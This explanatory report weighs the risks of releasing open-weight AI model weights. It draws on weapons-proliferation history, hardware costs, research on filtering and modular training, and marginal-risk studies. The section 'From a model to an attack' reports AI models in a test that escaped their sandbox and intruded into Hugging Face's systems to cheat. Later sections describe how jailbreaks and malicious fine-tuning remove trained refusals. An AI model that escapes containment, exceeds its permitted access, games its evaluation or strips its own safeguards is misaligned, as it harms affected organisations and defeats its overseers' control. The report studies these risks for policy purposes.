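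Staff at the US patent office check new applications against a list of sensitive subjects and send possible matches to the relevant government agency. The current list is secret, but *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) reports that the 1971 version included chemical warfare agents, but also solar generators and inflatable boats. If the agency's head believes that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order.

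The office then neither publishes the application nor grants a patent while the order lasts. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, some orders only restrict exports and let the inventor share the invention for legitimate business purposes. The strictest orders forbid all disclosure. An inventor who breaks an order risks a fine, prison and the loss of the patent. In peacetime an order lasts a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. Inventors can claim compensation, although the House committee called that right "more illusory than real".

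New secrecy orders rose sharply, according to US patent office figures published in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

| Fiscal year | In effect at year's end | New | Lifted | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

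The total number of secrecy orders reached 6,543 in fiscal 2025, including 18 new orders on private inventors, according to the video *Your patent sucks*. Most orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors, who often know from the start that their work is sensitive.

A secrecy order works less well against an inventor who publishes first. American law generally lets inventors disclose an invention up to a year before applying for a patent. Nestor argues that a 2013 change in the law widened this exception and so weakened the Act, because an order cannot make a published invention secret again. An order may also do little if the inventor applies first but publishes soon afterwards, as Google's researchers did with the transformer, because the government then has very little time to step in. The screening covers only patent applications, so it misses anyone who posts a dangerous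 method online without applying for a patent.

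## Why does a weight file spread more easily than a chemical process?

A weight file spreads easily because every copy works as well as the original. Chemical processes are harder to copy because a written description usually leaves out the tacit knowledge that firms like Du Pont had to acquire by practice.

### Tacit knowledge and nuclear weapons

Riding a bicycle is the usual example of tacit knowledge. Most cyclists could not explain how they balance, and children don't learn to ride from written instructions. Explicit knowledge can be recorded in a document or a computer file, so it can spread without the person who discovered it.

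In 1995 Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, argued that even nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge, although much of the relevant physics had long been public. Their paper, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), draws on the history of weapons programmes and interviews with nearly fifty current and former weapons laboratory staff.

The physicists who planned the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos expected building the bomb to be the easy part once they had the nuclear material. Their first plan, from the autumn of 1942, provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but most of the difficulty was in practical engineering that the physicists had taken for granted.

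Later bomb programmes started with much better information than the Americans had and still took longer. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, handed over a detailed description of the first bomb in 1945. Soviet scientists set out to copy it with Stalin's full backing and needed four years, slightly more than the Americans had spent on the original. Britain had documents and more than twenty team members who had worked at Los Alamos, but its bomb took five years and ended up with a different design. According to American officials, China gave Pakistan a proven design, and Pakistan still needed several years to master it.

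Iraq collected the open literature and bought much of its equipment from Western companies, but after some fifteen years of work it had no nuclear weapon when the Gulf War ended the effort in 1991. Inspectors found a shortage of skilled people, though an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also disabled an important reactor.

MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that none of this is conclusive. Each country had to produce nuclear material as well as design a weapon, so the years it took do not measure the design work alone. Some of the designers they interviewed opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a reason to stress judgement that only testing can teach. And the first test in each new country seems to have succeeded, which would be surprising if the essential skills could pass only from person to person. The record fits the more modest claim that newcomers can recreate tacit knowledge without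 a teacher but need years and a large staff to do it.

Tacit knowledge can also be lost. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the two sociologists estimated that there were a few dozen fully experienced American weapons designers and that the number was falling. If no one replaced them, a later generation would have to relearn much of the craft.

### Biological weapons and Aum Shinrikyo

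Biological weapons seem to demand even more practical skill, because living organisms react to small differences in their surroundings and handling. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley drew on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists and concluded that a lack of specialised knowledge is the greatest obstacle to making them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) had earlier warned that hiring experts and collecting information do not guarantee success, because a programme also has to organise its people so that they share what they know.

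The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo had more money and more trained scientists than most terrorist groups. In the 1990s it ran what Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls the most extensive biological weapons programme by a non-state group discovered so far, but the programme failed. The cult's chemical programme produced a working weapon, the nerve agent sarin, which members released in the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995. The attack eventually killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

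In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues studied both programmes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They interviewed leading members of the cult at length, including some on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). At the launch of the study's first edition, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, said that someone with the right training can follow a chemical recipe, but that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

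Even with chemistry, the cult achieved much less than it planned. It could buy buildings and equipment more easily than it could gain the ability to run them. Its large sarin plant never reached its intended output, and members hurriedly prepared the sarin for the Tokyo attack in a smaller laboratory.

One cult is weak evidence for a general rule, and a better biological team might have succeeded. Bleek also found that repeated failures did not deter the cult. A lack of skill may therefore only delay a group that is rich and determined enough to keep trying.

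Tacit knowledge may also be becoming less of a barrier. Nature's *The trouble with replication* describes British research suggesting that biological weapons are coming to depend on it less. MacKenzie and Spinardi had allowed for this in general terms, since people can turn some skills into written procedures or build them into machines.

### Why so many countries could build centrifuges

A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning machine that separates two forms of uranium, and a plant with enough of them can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Centrifuges have spread through both leaks and independent invention, which makes it harder to argue that tacit knowledge keeps dangerous technology contained.

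In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from his job with a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company. Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for bombs. Khan's network later sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran struggled for well over a decade before it could enrich uranium reliably, and Libya gave up its programme in 2003 without ever having a working plant.

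Braun and Chyba feared that such trade between developing countries would eventually make export controls pointless. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the US State Department, questioned whether most countries needed the trade. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly any state could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or materials that other countries could withhold.

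Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Fourteen countries had succeeded with few people and modest equipment, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Lack of access to technology had once held countries back, but that barrier faded in the 1970s and 1980s because ordinary engineering and manufacturing improved while the basic machine stayed the same. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said that the remaining hard part was running a research programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq had failed because of their political and bureaucratic institutions.

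A plant that makes uranium for bombs could also be small. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build one that produced enough uranium for one bomb a year. It might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014, and it would fit in a school cafeteria.

Kemp would keep export controls, which slow the spread of more advanced centrifuges and hinder badly organised states, but wants governments to put more effort into addressing why states seek nuclear weapons. American specialists have argued about that balance since 1945, and Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, doubts that one article will settle it.

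Kemp's findings are compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's. Building centrifuges still takes skill, but a country with an ordinary engineering industry now has much of that skill before it starts. Controls on equipment can delay such a country, but they become less effective as general industrial skill grows.

### What it takes to run a large open-weight model

Training a leading model takes a lot of tacit knowledge, but someone who downloads the weights needs hardly any of it. When Klaus Fuchs passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, Soviet scientists still needed their own laboratories and expertise to build a bomb, whereas someone who downloads weights gets a model that is already trained.

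Running the file takes some skill too, but people can write most of it down quickly. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model ranked just behind the leading closed models on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, and the team behind vLLM, a free program for running models, published instructions for running Kimi K3 the same day. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives a single command that starts the model on suitable hardware.

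Runpod, a company that rents out computing power, warns users in its guide about common mistakes, such as sending the download to the wrong disk or mistaking a normal half-hour start-up for a crash. Newcomers to chemical manufacturing often have to learn about comparable mistakes by making them. With software, once someone has written down a fix, it will usually work for anyone with the same program and chips.

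The main constraint is hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is another name for weights, and they have to fit in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. Moonshot stores most of them in four bits, or half a byte, each:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The actual file is 1.56 terabytes, because Moonshot stores some parts of the model at higher precision. Nvidia's B300, a current data-centre chip, has 288 gigabytes of memory. Six of them could hold the file, but the model also needs memory for the text it is processing, so the standard set-up uses eight, with about 2.3 terabytes in total. Eight of Nvidia's B200 chips would be about 25 gigabytes short of holding the file alone, so vLLM recommends sixteen.

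Runpod charged $71.92 an hour for eight B300s, but prices vary widely between companies. Thunder Compute's *NVIDIA B300 Pricing* found hourly rates from $7.10 to $17.80 per chip in October 2026, or about $57 to $142 for eight. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an hourly market price of $10.85 per chip on 28 November, or about $87 for eight.

Downloading the file takes 20 to 60 minutes, and starting the model takes about 30 more. At Runpod's price, renting the hardware for an hour of preparation and an eight-hour working day would cost about $650, while developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

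For that price, Runpod's set-up can serve only a few users at once and handle about 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, although the model was built for a million. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for a commercial service, which would cost about $575 an hour at Runpod's rate. A small criminal group might not need that many chips, but it would if it wanted to run hundreds of copies of the model at the same time.

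A new actor also doesn't need the newest chips. On 28 July the cloud company Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 of Nvidia's older H100s for $64 an hour, although the official instructions did not include those chips. The guide *Kimi K3* for SGLang, another free program, also lists set-ups for Huawei's Ascend chips, so a country that cannot buy from Nvidia has an alternative.

Small models need far less. One with 30 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* lists the cheapest rental of this card at $0.06 an hour. Many people already own a suitable card.

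A 30-billion-parameter model is usually much less capable than Kimi K3, and Kimi K3 is too large for a home computer even when compressed. According to Runpod, a version cut to roughly one bit per weight still takes up 594 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of about 25 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each.

### Copying, inspection and recall

The table shows a new actor's position with each technology. The chemical column covers an industrial process whose written description is public, and the last column covers a model the size of Kimi K3.

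| | Chemical process | Centrifuge plant | Weight file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | A new plant and often years of trial runs | From about $20 million for a small, basic plant | Storage and a download of about an hour |
| Skill needed | Trained chemists and engineers with practical experience | A handful of engineers, a few dozen technicians and a competent organisation | Enough computing skill to follow a published guide |
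| Physical inputs | Raw materials, equipment and power | Uranium, machine parts and modest power | Eight or more data-centre chips, which users can rent |
| Visibility to inspectors | Often visible, but a plant can resemble a lawful one | Low for a small secret plant | Very low on a private computer, higher in a rented data centre |
| Can anyone recall it? | Authorities can seize equipment, but not knowledge | Inspectors can remove machines, but not knowledge | No, once people have made copies |

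Inspectors might struggle to find either a small centrifuge plant or a private copy of a model. Kemp considers secret centrifuge programmes extremely hard to detect. But a plant has a fixed location, and its owners need uranium. Govrin points out in *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* that a downloaded model can run on a computer with no internet connection, so its developer would have no way to see what people ask it. Someone who rents chips is easier to trace, because the rental company has their account and payment records, although it may not know what they use the chips for.

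Removing equipment also works better against a plant, as in Libya, than against a model that other people have already copied.

### From a model to an attack

Copying a model brings someone closest to causing serious harm in cyberattacks, because software can carry out the whole attack. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, to get information that helped them cheat. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how the models exploited an unknown flaw and moved from system to system. OpenAI had not released these models' weights, but the incident shows that an AI system can carry out a real intrusion without laboratory skill or special materials.

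Biological and chemical attacks require materials and physical work, and a trial with 153 people found no significant benefit from AI help in completing a multi-stage laboratory task. CSIS describes a 2026 project in which researchers used AI to design viruses that infect only bacteria. They generated thousands of candidates and tested nearly 300, of which 16 worked. Even experts needed specially adapted models, synthetic DNA and extensive laboratory testing to do this.

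The same model could therefore help a well-equipped organisation more than a novice. CSIS cites a 2025 paper by David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who argue that AI may make tacit knowledge less of a barrier for states that already have nuclear scientists and a civilian nuclear industry. Such a state has many of the materials and buildings a novice lacks, and a model's advice might replace some of the years of trial and error that earlier programmes went through.

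## What does a release hand over, and can dangerous capabilities be removed first?

A developer that hosts its own model can turn customers away, monitor their requests and shut the model down. It loses that control over any copy of the weights it publishes. People who download the weights get the model's abilities, and they can often undo any training to refuse harmful requests. Some developers and researchers have therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. This has worked fairly well for biology in small models, and much less well for hacking.

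### Which safeguards survive

The table lists the main safeguards on a hosted model and what becomes of each when the weights are public.

| Safeguard | On a hosted service | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | The developer can vet users and reserve sensitive abilities for some of them | Lost, because anyone can get a copy |
| Filters on requests and answers | A separate program blocks dangerous exchanges | The developer can publish the filter too, but users can leave it off |
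| Monitoring | The developer can look for signs of misuse | Lost on private computers |
| Account bans | The developer can cut off a user | Lost |
| Updates | A fix reaches every user at once | A fix reaches only people who choose to install it |
| Withdrawal | The developer can end the service | Existing copies keep working |
| Trained refusals | Part of the weights | Still there, but holders of the weights can often undo them |
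| Missing knowledge | The model never learned the material | Still missing, and harder to put back |

Users of closed models keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals. Casper and colleagues note that researchers in several experiments have also weakened a closed model's safeguards through the fine-tuning that some developers offer customers. But a developer that hosts its model has a chance to notice the attack, ban the account and repair the weakness for everyone.

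Because nobody can recall published weights, their safeguards have to withstand attacks that people invent after the release, while safeguards on a hosted service only have to last until the next update.

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can run filters and ban users. That protects against careless or casual misuse, but someone with worse intentions can move to a less strict host or rent chips and run the model themselves.

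### Why trained refusals are easy to undo

Teaching a model to refuse a request does not remove the knowledge it would need to answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over the model's existing abilities. A little more fine-tuning can remove the wrapper.

Researchers measure a safeguard's resistance partly in training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, further training has consistently undone even the best fine-tuning safeguards within dozens of steps. Some methods are designed to resist tampering, and their inventors often report that they withstand thousands of training examples or more. When other teams attacked these methods, the best lasted only around several hundred steps. The longer-lasting methods tended to damage the model's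 general knowledge and fluency.

Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to remove the safeguards themselves, because one person with the necessary skill can do it and share the result. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel found thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced models on Hugging Face, including hundreds made from OpenAI's gpt-oss.

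Some people use these versions only because they dislike a model that refuses harmless questions. But Casper and colleagues also cite models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks, and report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Users can also weaken a safeguard by accident. A company might fine-tune a model on its own documents and not notice that the model has lost some of its refusals. Özcan and colleagues point out that standard tests often fail to detect this change.

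### Filtering biology out of the training data

Removing knowledge from a finished model is hard, so an alternative is to leave it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this by training several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data they had filtered to remove material related to biological threats.

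The researchers used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on sensitive biology. In the filter's first stage, a simple program searched the training data for documents containing at least two of these terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two and needed no further check. In the second stage, a small classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories, separated the remaining documents that were about the sensitive subject from those that only used some of the same words.

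The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The team also tried a cruder version that skipped the classifier and deleted every document the word search had flagged. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage, many of them harmless.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, against 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also ran a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer separately.

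The filtered models did about as well as chance on the harder version of the test. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, although an alternative method called circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more. Circuit breaking uses extra training to disrupt a finished model's internal processing of harmful material. The filtered models showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

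Filtering did best when the team tried to teach the missing material back. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as the safeguards that developers add after training could withstand. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered knowledge, so a filtered model is much less likely to become dangerous by accident.

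The resistance has a limit, though, and the team tested it only up to 10,000 training steps. Casper and colleagues, several of whom worked on the filtering study, warn that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting the right training material might be a bigger obstacle than paying for computing, but nobody knows how much bigger. Filtering probably does more to stop a novice than to stop a state laboratory, which could collect the material and hire people who understand it.

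### When the user supplies what is missing

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary. Given the summary, the filtered models did well but models that had undergone circuit breaking did not, so the two methods complement each other. However, none of the defences held when the team both trained the models further and supplied the information.

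This weakness matters less than it seems, because a person who can find the right paper could read it without a model. The model adds something only if it finds, explains or connects information better than its user can. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model that knows little about a field might do this worse, since human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. They know of no direct test of this in large models. The multiple-choice questions cannot show it either, because they measure recall of facts and not whether a model could guide someone through months of laboratory work.

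O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models on false biology to make the real knowledge harder to restore, but this failed. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

It is also unclear how well filtering works in much larger models. Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion parameters, is about 400 times the size of the models in this study. Larger models may learn more from the few documents that a filter misses, and may infer dangerous facts from harmless ones. A filter also has to work in every language in the training data. Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective in one test involving gpt-oss, and that developers seldom publish enough detail about their filters to explain why some work and others don't.

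According to the same review, filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and works less well on narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as rudeness. The review lists hacking as an open question, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

### Moonshot's attempt to filter out hacking

In October 2026 Moonshot AI supplied some evidence on that question when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of Kimi K3. During development, the company had noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot attributed this to security material in the general data for a middle stage of training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked.

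Moonshot removed the security material from both stages of training and kept the general coding tasks. It said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It then compared the filtered model with a similar version trained with the security material left in.

For the comparison, Moonshot used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Moonshot gave the model the program, its source code and a short hint. The model had three attempts to build an exploit that could run any code on the target with the software's usual protections switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also reports Moonshot's scores for two other open-weight models.

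| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the filtering | 90.5% |

Filtering lowered the score by 9.5 points, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. The unfiltered version scored 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3, so the filter removed about a sixth of the improvement.

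Even that may overstate how precisely Moonshot measured the effect. All four scores are consistent with a test of 21 tasks, with 7, 17, 18 and 19 solved. A larger test could give the same percentages, but if there were only 21 tasks, the filter's whole effect was a difference of two tasks, which could easily be chance.

The most likely reason for the small effect is that exploiting software draws on the same skills as writing it. A programmer who fixes a crash has to read unfamiliar code, work out how a particular input caused the fault, and test one idea after another. Someone who exploits the crash does much the same, then works out how to use the fault in an attack. A model that learns to fix crashes through thousands of coding tasks has learned much of what it needs to exploit them, even if none of those tasks mentioned security.

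The filter's late start may also have contributed. Moonshot's Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as a "post-trained version of Kimi K3", which means Moonshot trained the finished K3 further. The filter could not affect anything K3 had already learned, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the start of training. Moonshot's comparison cannot separate the effect of the overlap with coding from that of the late start, so it doesn't show that a filter applied from the beginning would fail.

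A second company's work on the same weights supports the first explanation. Cognition, an American maker of coding tools, further trained the open weights of Kimi K3 with reinforcement learning to produce a coding model, SWE-2.1. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) attributes much of the gain in coding to training aimed at general intelligence and long tasks, and reports that this also improved other skills, "especially cybersecurity". On ExploitGym, a different test of exploiting software flaws, SWE-2.1 scored 27.3%, compared with 12.1% for Cognition's previous model, also built on Kimi K3, and 20.7% for Kimi K3.1.

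Cognition started from the older, unfiltered model, so it did not undo Moonshot's filter. But its result suggests that a company that trained K3.1 Pro further on difficult coding work might well restore, without meaning to, some of the hacking ability that Moonshot had removed.

K3.1 Pro became a very good coding model despite filtering. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of realistic programming tasks, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot presumably wanted a good coding model, but a developer who wanted a model that was bad at exploiting software would probably have to make it worse at programming too, and few customers would choose such a model.

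According to Maier, Moonshot defended the release by arguing that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By Moonshot's own figures, DeepSeek's open-weight model was also slightly better at exploiting flaws, so an attacker could download that model instead. On this reasoning, the filter mattered more as an example to other developers than for what it removed from K3.1 Pro. Maier suggests asking other developers to publish the same comparison with and without filtering.

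### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with good reasons to use it. A model trained without virology is little help to someone developing a vaccine. A developer could train one model with the sensitive material and another without it, but training a leading model twice would be extremely expensive.

Researchers at the technology company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, have developed a way to get both versions from one training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. It adds a few extra processing units to each layer of the network, grouped into modules, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on ordinary text, it learns in the usual way. When it trains on virology, it can use all its general knowledge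 to make predictions, but the training mostly or only adjusts the weights in the virology module. Most of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in that module, which the developer can delete.

Roland and colleagues started with a very small model trained on two million children's stories, each labelled with a topic such as "Aliens". When they deleted the module for a topic, the model performed almost exactly like one trained without stories on that topic.

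They then trained a model with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of programming. Each module could be kept or deleted, so one training run gave 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject almost as well as filtering that subject out of the training data, and general performance stayed close to that of a model trained on everything.

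The deleted knowledge was also about as hard to restore as knowledge that filtering had kept out. An "unlearning" method, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, did much worse, because the model recovered almost all of the knowledge after some further training.

A simpler approach did nearly as well in most of these tests. The researchers trained a model on filtered data, then put the sensitive knowledge into a small, detachable add-on. GRAM was better when they used several modules at once. It also beat ordinary filtering when half the training data had no labels, because the sensitive modules absorbed much of the unlabelled material on their subjects. That could be an advantage, since nobody can label trillions of tokens without mistakes.

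A developer could publish a version of the model without the sensitive modules and keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted customers. It would have to delete those modules from the published file, because anyone with the file could turn them back on if they were only switched off. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic named modular training among the methods that might make them safer. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones, but in the same statement it opposed a ban on open-weight models.

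So far GRAM has been tested only in research experiments. The largest model had 5 billion parameters, even smaller than those in the biology study. Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text on each subject, not whether they could help with a real task. They had also not yet worked out how to train such a model to follow instructions, which every chatbot must do.

Their results across seven model sizes are partly encouraging. When they deleted the virology module, larger models fell further behind complete models of the same size. But larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. People worried about misuse care about how much a model can do, and a very large model might still do a good deal without the module.

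Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Judging by Moonshot's experience, hacking may well be one of them. A cybersecurity module could hold facts about particular flaws and attack tools, but training on ordinary programming would still teach the general weights how to read code and find mistakes in it.

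### Testing and releasing in stages

A developer who cannot remove a capability can at least find out how dangerous the model might become in other people's hands by testing it after deliberate attempts to undo its safeguards, as well as in the form it will release. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running such tests after hostile fine-tuning and before release. They also found no agreed standard for how hard testers should try to undo the safeguards. A safeguard that survives one kind of tampering may fail against another, so a developer could pass an easy test with a superficial defence.

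A developer can also offer a model as a hosted service before publishing the weights, which gives it time to watch for unexpected uses, improve the safeguards or call off the release. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro in its apps and API on 23 October 2026, and the weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). That left less than two weeks to learn from real users, and anyone intending serious misuse would have had reason to hide it until they had their own copy.

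Several technical schemes would give users part of a model while the developer kept some control, but none is ready for the largest models:

- **Splitting the model.** The developer keeps some layers on its own servers, so the published part cannot run alone. Attackers can reconstruct the missing part if it is small, and the constant traffic between the two halves slows the model down.
- **Locking it to certain chips.** The model runs only on approved hardware. Users would have to buy secure, specialised equipment.
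- **Encrypting the weights.** Users run a scrambled model that only the developer can prepare inputs for. This works for models with tens of millions of parameters, while Kimi K3 has at least tens of thousands of times as many.

After weights are released, investigators may still be able to trace them. A developer can build a watermark into the weights, such as an unusual response to a particular input, and researchers can compare two sets of weights to judge whether one model descends from the other. These methods could help a developer prove that someone broke its licence, or help police connect a model used in a crime to its source.

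## How much does a release add to what attackers could already do?

People can usually remove a released model's refusals, so the risk of releasing it depends largely on how much the model adds, without those refusals, to the tools attackers already have. The most detailed public study of a single release looked at OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in 2025, and found that it added little. Trials in biology suggest that AI helps novices a great deal with work on a computer, and much less, if at all, in a laboratory. Most of this evidence is older than the strongest open-weight models of 2026.

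### Calculating marginal risk

In its simplest form, marginal risk is the product of three quantities:

marginal risk = number of attempts × increase in the chance of success × harm per success

A model's uplift is how much it raises attackers' chance of success over the baseline, which is whatever they could use if the developer had not released the model.

A release can also raise the number of attempts, because a free model that runs in private may tempt people who would not otherwise have tried. The calculation then has to compare all the expected successes with and without the release:

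marginal risk = (attempts with release × chance with release − attempts without × chance without) × harm per success

The numbers in this example are all invented. Suppose 100 groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack, each success does $50 million of damage, and groups that use the released model succeed 5% of the time. The table shows the extra harm per year for three baselines, first with 100 attempts and then with 120, if the release prompts 20 more.

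| Baseline | Chance of success without the release | Extra harm, 100 attempts | Extra harm, 120 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 2% | $150 million | $200 million |
| Closed models with safeguards | 4% | $50 million | $100 million |
| Open-weight models already available | 4.8% | $10 million | $60 million |

With 100 attempts, the same release looks 15 times as harmful when compared with web search as when compared with existing open-weight models. The extra attempts matter most in the bottom row, where they multiply the harm by six. Nobody has good figures for how many people a release would lead to attempt an attack, and none of the studies below measures this.

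A developer deciding whether to publish a model should compare it with everything else attackers could get, which now includes many open-weight models. Web search is the right baseline for measuring how much AI as a whole has helped attackers, rather than how much one release adds.

Closed models are harder to count as part of what attackers could already do, because their contribution depends on how often their safeguards fail and shrinks whenever the developer repairs those safeguards. If someone releases a model's weights on the grounds that "ChatGPT would tell you anyway", the weights remain available even after ChatGPT's safeguards are repaired.

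In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out the marginal-risk framework for open models. They found that existing research was insufficient to say how much risk these models added in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In 2026, Casper and colleagues still considered it unclear how the risks from open-weight and closed models would compare.

The framework gained support quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which experts wrote for a large group of governments, describes a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk is the right way to judge openness, but adds that companies or regulators should first decide how much total risk they will tolerate.

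### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

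The team first used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals, rewarding the model for answering unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero without harming the model's general abilities. The team then trained the model further in two subjects.

In biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web while answering questions about laboratory methods and biological threats. Early experiments had shown that it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the written instructions for experiments. So they had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find the errors.

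In cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks a deliberately vulnerable program or code to find hidden text. The model could browse the web, but the researchers blocked sites that published the solutions. They tested it on harder challenges meant for professionals and on five simulated computer networks, where an attack takes many steps.

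They compared the biology results with those of o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it. In cybersecurity, they compared gpt-oss only with the ordinary o3, which hardly ever refused.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
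|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge in biology, multiple choice | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search |
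| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
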